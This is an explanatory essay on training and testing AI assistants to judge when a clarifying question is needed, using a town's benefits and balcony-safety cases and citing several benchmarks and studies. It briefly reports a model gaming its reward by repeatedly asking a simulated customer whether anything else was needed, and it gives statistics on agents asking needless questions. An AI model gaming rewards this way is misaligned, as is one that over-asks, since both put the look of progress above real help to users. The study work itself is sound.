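Most of these methods train models on simulated users, and a model can learn to exploit how they behave. In Deng and colleagues' early experiments, the simulated customer revealed the next part of its goal even when the question was vague. The model learned to earn high rewards by repeatedly asking whether the customer had anything to add. The researchers fixed this with a stricter simulator that answers such questions with "No, that's all" and gives details only in reply to specific ones.

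A simulated user can also reveal information that a real user wouldn't have. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulator the answer that the user was looking for. They discarded replies that stated the answer outright, but subtler hints may have remained. This could be one reason why asking also helped with questions that had only one accepted answer. Llama 3's F1 score on those was 31.2 when it answered directly and 42.9 when it asked first.

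Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user is cooperative and accurate. Training only on such users gives a model no practice in handling "I don't know" and no reason to doubt a convenient answer. Training can at least include simulated users who don't know, refuse to answer or misunderstand the question, but how well a simulator represents real people still needs its own test.

Having real people rate the complete conversation would not necessarily solve this. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants rated recommendations that broke a stated requirement only 0.35 points less useful than correct ones. A model trained on such ratings would earn little extra reward for a correct answer. For a benefits claim, the reward should depend on the correct label, whether or not the claimant liked the conversation.

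Automatic labels can also miss cases where a question is needed. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several models answer the same request and treats disagreement as a sign that the assistant should ask a question. If every model assumes that the tenant's landlord is a stranger, they will all say she qualifies, and the request will look clear. Because models can agree even when essential information is missing, *CLAIM* also has another model check whether the request is complete. Here, that check works only if the other model knows the rule about relatives.

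### Training with unequal costs

Models can learn to request information less often when its price is higher. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that orders medical tests before making a diagnosis. When the researchers trained it with a very high price for one common blood test, it ordered that test in 2.5% of cases instead of 19.2%. Its diagnoses also became less accurate, with one F1 score falling from 84.1 to 81.9. Setting the price too high would therefore do harm.

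Berant and colleagues trained a model to adapt to changes in the penalty for asking a question. They stated the penalty in the prompt and rewarded accuracy minus the penalties for asking and for long answers. For each request and set of penalties, they simulated many conversations and found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the possible readings of the request. They then trained the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging matters because a guess can earn a high reward by luck, and training on lucky guesses would teach the model to guess.

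A trained Gemma 2 9B model asked a question on about 55% of requests when there was no penalty for asking, and on 18% when the penalty was highest. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. A town could use this method to change the penalty without retraining its assistant.

But all wrong answers on the same topic get the same reward, which would be a serious flaw in the balcony assistant. Suppose a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and asking a question deducts 0.1. If the chance of danger is 5%, answering "low risk" earns 0.95 on average, while asking first and then labeling correctly earns 0.9. The model therefore learns not to ask, even though asking would be the better choice given the town's own losses.

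Setting the right losses may not be enough, because some training algorithms rescale them. The methods of Deng et al. and Li et al. compare several attempts at the same case. They subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward, then divide the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose the model asks in half its attempts at a balcony case and answers "low risk" in the other half. Asking always scores −1, while answering scores −100 if the balcony is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. After the division, the better choice gets +1 and the worse one gets −1 in both cases. The dangerous case therefore encourages asking only as strongly as the harmless case discourages it. If only 5% of the balconies are dangerous, the model learns not to ask, because the division has removed the effect of the larger loss.

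Developers could avoid this by leaving out the division. They could also average the rewards over dangerous and harmless versions of the same message before comparing the choices, much as Berant and colleagues average over readings.

Researchers can estimate what trade-off a trained model has learned. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) does this for triage by asking a model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. The researchers then calculate which relative weighting of missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals best explains the model's choices.

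### What the training cases would need

A developer's written policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, could help people label training cases. When the case is a blurry photo of a pill bottle, a rater can easily apply the policy's advice on when to ask. For the tenant's message, the rater would have to know that the scheme excludes people who rent from relatives, so labels for such cases have to come from the scheme's rules or from someone who knows them well.

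If the town wrote its rules as a program, it could produce many of the labels automatically by hiding one fact in a complete case and checking whether the result depends on it. If the fact about the landlord were hidden, the tenant with 4,000 in savings would be an example of when to ask, and the same tenant with 40,000 would be a hard negative. Another hard negative could mention early in the message that the tenant found the flat through an agency and had never met the owner.

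The training cases should reflect how common each fact is among real applicants, or the model will learn to ask too often about rare ones. Each case would need to state how much the town loses from each kind of error, and these losses should vary between schemes so that the model learns to use them.

The rules should vary too. A model trained on only one rent supplement may memorize that it should ask about landlords, and keep asking after the town drops its landlord rule. Training on many schemes, with each scheme's rules in the prompt, would reward the model for working out which facts matter. Testing it on schemes it hasn't seen would show whether it had learned to do that. A checklist that the system enforces at run time could still catch questions the model omits.

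Finally, the model needs options besides asking and answering. When the lease is on file, the model should get a higher reward for reading it than for asking the tenant. When the tenant doesn't know who owns the company she rents from, the best response is a conditional answer or a referral to an official. The training set would also need cases where every fact is known but the rule is unclear, like the one in which her brother owns half the company. A model trained only on cases with missing facts might respond to these by asking her another question.

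## How should the judgement be tested?

If nine in ten tenants rent from strangers, an assistant that assumes every tenant does and never asks about the landlord will get 90% of its labels right. Scoring only the final label doesn't distinguish this assistant from a careful one. The test must also record whether the assistant asked, and include cases where asking would be a mistake.

### Three versions of each case

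Suppose a tester starts with a complete description of the tenant: she is 58, lost her job in March, has 4,000 in savings and rents from a stranger. A second version leaves out the landlord. A third leaves out only her age, which the scheme doesn't use. A good assistant classifies the first and third versions immediately and asks a question only in the second.

The third version catches a model that reacts to any gap or has learned that short descriptions tend to be incomplete. For this to work, the two missing facts should be about the same length. The tester can also include hard negatives, such as the tenant with 40,000 in savings, to catch a model that has only memorized a question about landlords.

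A model that never asks makes the right choice in two of the three versions, so a score of 67% is very weak evidence of good judgement. One remedy is to give credit only when the model makes the right choice in all three, so that a model that never asks and one that always asks both score zero.

### Who decides that a fact is decisive?

If the town has written its rules as a program, the program can decide, just as it can for training cases. Otherwise people have to judge. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, annotators had to consider whether a solution produced without the fact would be wrong or unusable, or would only need polishing. Each task was then checked with models, which had to solve it no more than 5% of the time without the chance to ask, while at least one had to solve it nearly 90% of the time with the facts restored.

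The 5% check doesn't suit classification, because a model that guesses between two labels will often be right. The benchmark also rejects facts that an experienced developer could guess, such as a common default setting. A tenant's relationship to their landlord can be guessed in the same way, since most landlords are strangers. A test on benefits cases therefore has to use the rules to show that a fact is decisive.

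Experts won't always agree. In the triage study by Bean and colleagues, three doctors revised each scenario until they were unanimous about the right level of care. This gives a clear answer key but removes the borderline cases an assistant will meet in practice. Luo and colleagues had two annotators decide independently which ambiguous requests to keep in their benchmark, and they agreed on 86% of a sample. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.60, which implies they would have agreed on about 66% by chance.

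Luo and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion, which can hide a real dispute. It is safer for each expert to write down a decision and a reason before any discussion. If the experts read the description differently, the tester can rewrite it. If they read the rule differently, as they might when the tenant's brother owns half the company she rents from, the case belongs in a separate set where the right response is to explain the competing readings or defer. Counting the case as a missed question would penalize a model for not asking something the tenant can't answer.

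### Removing facts automatically

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used trials instead of expert opinion to find out which facts mattered. It started with complete office, programming and tool-use tasks for AI agents. A model identified the pieces of information in each task and estimated whether an agent would fail without each piece and whether it could work out the missing information anyway. The model then rewrote the task with one or two pieces removed. For example, a payroll task lost the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings.

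Agents attempted each shortened task several times. The researchers called a task "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if only some succeeded, and "benign" if all succeeded. They discarded tasks that shortening had turned into different but complete requests. For instance, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" is still a valid request without the ages. The final set has 285 tasks.

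The benign tasks are the closest match to the version with an irrelevant fact removed, but trials like these could mislead a benefits office. If the tenant's landlord is a stranger, a model that assumes so will succeed every time, and the missing fact about the landlord will count as benign. The tester would also have to run trials in which the landlord is her brother to see that the same assumption fails there.

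Another model then flagged agents' questions that asked for information already in the task, repeated an earlier question, or asked about things the agent could have found out itself. It flagged over-asking in 38% of the trials where GPT-5.2 asked a question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of the outcome-critical trials and 58% of the benign ones, so whether it asked depended only partly on whether it needed the answer. Both rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the prompt warned the agents that critical information might be missing.

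The model also flagged it as a fault when agents asked several questions together, but some questions, like the two about the width of the balcony crack, are useful only as a pair.

### Gaps that people leave

Deleting a fact from a test case leaves a more obvious gap than most people leave when they describe a case. Pu and colleagues also tried replacing facts with vague phrases, such as changing a header color from "skyblue (#87CEEB)" to "a specific shade of blue". Gemini 3 Flash completed 30% of the office tasks at least once in three attempts after deletions, but only 19% after vague replacements. The researchers suggest that a vague phrase leads models to guess wrongly with confidence, while a deletion may be easier to notice. Their published set uses only deletions.

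Applicants often give vague details, such as "about four to five thousand" or "the Hallorans, who are family", so a test made only by deleting facts may make a model look better than it is. For more natural gaps, a tester can give laypeople a complete case and ask them to describe it in their own words, without telling them which facts matter, much as participants in Bean and colleagues' study described their scenarios to a chatbot. The complete case provides the correct label, and experts can mark which decisive facts each person left out.

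### Counting missed and needless questions

Ask recall falls when a model misses questions, and ask precision falls when it asks needless ones. Suppose two models each classify 100 complete cases and 100 cases that lack a decisive fact, asking at most one question per case:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cases in which it asks | 5 | 40 |
| Incomplete cases in which it asks | 30 | 90 |
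| Ask recall | 30% | 90% |
| Ask precision | 86% | 69% |
| Total cost if a missed question costs 10 and a needless one 1 | 705 | 140 |
| Total cost if a missed question costs 2 and a needless one 10 | 190 | 420 |

Model A fails to ask 70 needed questions and asks 5 needless ones, so its first total is 70 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 705. Model B misses 60 fewer questions but asks 35 more needless ones, so it is the better choice unless a needless question is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a missed one. That would be unusual in triage or benefits, where a missed question can lead to a wrong label.

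The comparison also depends on how many real cases are incomplete. If only one in ten were, model A's precision would fall to 40% and model B's to 20%, with no change in either model. Model B would then be better only if a missed question were more than 5.25 times as bad as a needless one. In Colorado, where adjudicators sought more facts in most claims, the calculation would instead favor model B even more. A tester should therefore also report how often each model asks about complete cases (5% and 40% here), because that figure doesn't depend on the share of cases that are incomplete.

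HiL-Bench combines precision and recall into an F1 score, which discourages a model from asking about everything. An agent that needed 50 questions to find four of five missing facts would score only 14.5%. But the formula doesn't include the town's costs, so it gives model A 44% and model B 78% even when those costs make A the better choice.

The benchmark also counts individual questions and missing facts rather than cases, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. They show that precision means little by itself. Of the ten models on its leaderboard, Kimi K2.6 had the highest precision, at 62%, but found only 29% of the missing facts and solved 15% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 had a precision of 53%, found 53% of the facts and solved 29% of the tasks.

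### What else to score

A model can ask at the right time but about the wrong thing, so the test should check whether its question would obtain the decisive fact. "Can you tell me more about your housing?" shouldn't earn full credit, even if the tenant happens to mention her brother. HiL-Bench treats such broad questions as irrelevant.

The test should also check whether the model labels the case correctly after it gets an answer. Zhang and Choi separated this from the decision to ask by giving the model a ready-made question and answer whenever it chose to ask. They then limited the share of cases in which it could ask and measured its accuracy. Every model gets the same number of questions, so a model gains no advantage by asking more often.

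Their results also show that the choice of cases affects how useful asking appears. Clarifications raised GPT-3's score on factual questions by 10 points when common readings counted for more, and by 18 points when every reading counted equally. A benefits test with realistic proportions of cases will show how the average tenant fares. The town also needs a separate score for the minority who rent from relatives, because they are the people a wrong assumption hurts.

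HiL-Bench and *LHAW* count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. That is too generous for a benefits decision, because the tenant's case gets only one attempt. If each attempt independently had a 40% chance of success, the expected score would be 78%.

Some cases unfold over several messages. If an assistant makes the right choice 80% of the time at each of three stages, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all three right in only about half of the cases. Scoring only the last stage would hide the earlier mistakes and, as CARE-Bench showed, leave out most of the decisions that call for a question. The assistant may also need to read something before it can notice that a fact is missing. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request. A test that uses benefits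 cases should likewise let the assistant read the scheme's rules.

Finally, the test should vary only the stated loss from a missed danger and check whether the model asks for facts more often when that loss is larger. If a balcony has a 5% chance of being dangerous, a model that makes the same choice whether the loss is 100 or 10 is not taking the size of the loss into account.

Pu and colleagues varied how disruptive a question would be to the user. Over 300 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user waiting to help and 124 when it described a busy executive. But the first prompt also told the model not to guess, and the second told it to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The model may have followed those instructions without weighing whether a question was worth the interruption.

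### Simulated users

If a test continues after the assistant's first question, someone has to answer that question. Most researchers use a simulated user, which makes it practical to run thousands of conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites growing evidence that ordinary chat models are poor substitutes for people because their messages are predictable, cooperative and well organized. A simulated user may also have information that a real user lacks. The one in *LHAW* can read the complete task, but a real tenant may not know who owns her building.

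Researchers have published several direct comparisons of simulated and real users since *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described them as scarce. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. A simulator might give a name, email address and order number at once, while a customer would say only that she needed help with a return. If the simulated user volunteers the decisive fact, the test can't show whether the assistant would have asked for it.

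More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people they had observed, its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

A tester can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error varies from task to task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent with simulated shoppers and with people in four countries. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulator, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 31% of the time. Some of the second gap may be luck, since the researchers chose those tasks because of the failed runs. Changing only the model that played the shopper also changed the agent's success rate, from 67% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 76% with Sonnet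 4.5.

The agent succeeded at 51% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator also predicted the second group's results less accurately, so a town that tested only with simulated tenants could miss a disparity like this.

Simulated patients have similar problems. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4o, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using the same chatbots. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the simulated patients were always right or always wrong. Their success on a scenario only weakly predicted how well people did on it.

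*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) is more favorable to simulation. Among the simulated patients it compared, those played by GPT-4o behaved most like three physicians playing patients, and replacing GPT-4o with a DeepSeek model left the overall pattern of results largely unchanged. But physicians know which symptoms matter, so they aren't typical patients either, and two simulators can produce similar results because they share faults.

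Simulators are still useful for comparing many versions of an assistant. The Sim2Real paper recommends repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the assistants rank in the same order. The simulated tenants should know only what a real tenant would know.

### Models as judges

Testers often also use another model to grade the questions. This works best when the grading task is narrow. In HiL-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B only checks whether a question targets one of the missing facts on a list. Compared with human labels, it had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, so it rejected about one valid question in eleven. A judge with that error rate would lower model B's measured recall from 90% to about 82%.

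Judgments of overall quality are less reliable. In the Sim2Real study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, overestimated people's willingness to use it again, and slightly underestimated how often it had completed the task. The Claude model that sorted HiL-Bench's failures into types was almost perfectly consistent across runs, but a judge that repeated the same mistake would be too, so the researchers also checked samples by hand.

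Participants' own ratings are a poor substitute for the correct label in testing, as they are in training. Of the conversations that failed the automatic check in the Sim2Real study, people considered 71% successful. Some may have found an acceptable solution that the check didn't allow for, while others may not have noticed a mistake.

### After the assistant goes into use

A test can include only the gaps that its makers thought of or found in their sample of messages. Once the assistant is in use, the town can learn about others from the assistant's mistakes. Whenever an official corrects a category, the town should record which fact changed it and whether the assistant had asked about that fact. If the landlord turns out to be the tenant's brother and the assistant never asked whether they were related, it missed a question. If it asked and she said he was a stranger, the town needs a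 better way to check answers. If it knew and still called her eligible, it misapplied the rule.

Corrections reveal only the errors that somebody looks for. The town should therefore also investigate a random sample of cases, including those that nobody has questioned. Even if it checked 200 "eligible" labels and found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

Appeals help find wrong denials, but few people will appeal a decision that mistakenly gives them money. Some people with a good case won't appeal either, because they don't understand the decision or can't face more paperwork. A fall in appeals could mean that decisions have improved or that appealing has become harder. The facts that lead to successful appeals are more informative than the number of appeals, especially if the same fact is often missing from the original decisions.

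The town can record the last question each person was asked before abandoning the conversation. If many tenants leave when the assistant asks for a lease, they may not have one available. Others may leave because they have realized they don't qualify, so the town needs to contact a sample of them to find out why they left. It could also randomize the order of the questions to see whether people object to a particular question or are just tired of answering.

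The town can turn each confirmed mistake into a new test case with three versions, changing the personal details. It should keep some of these cases out of the assistant's training and run them again whenever the developer updates the model or the council changes the scheme.
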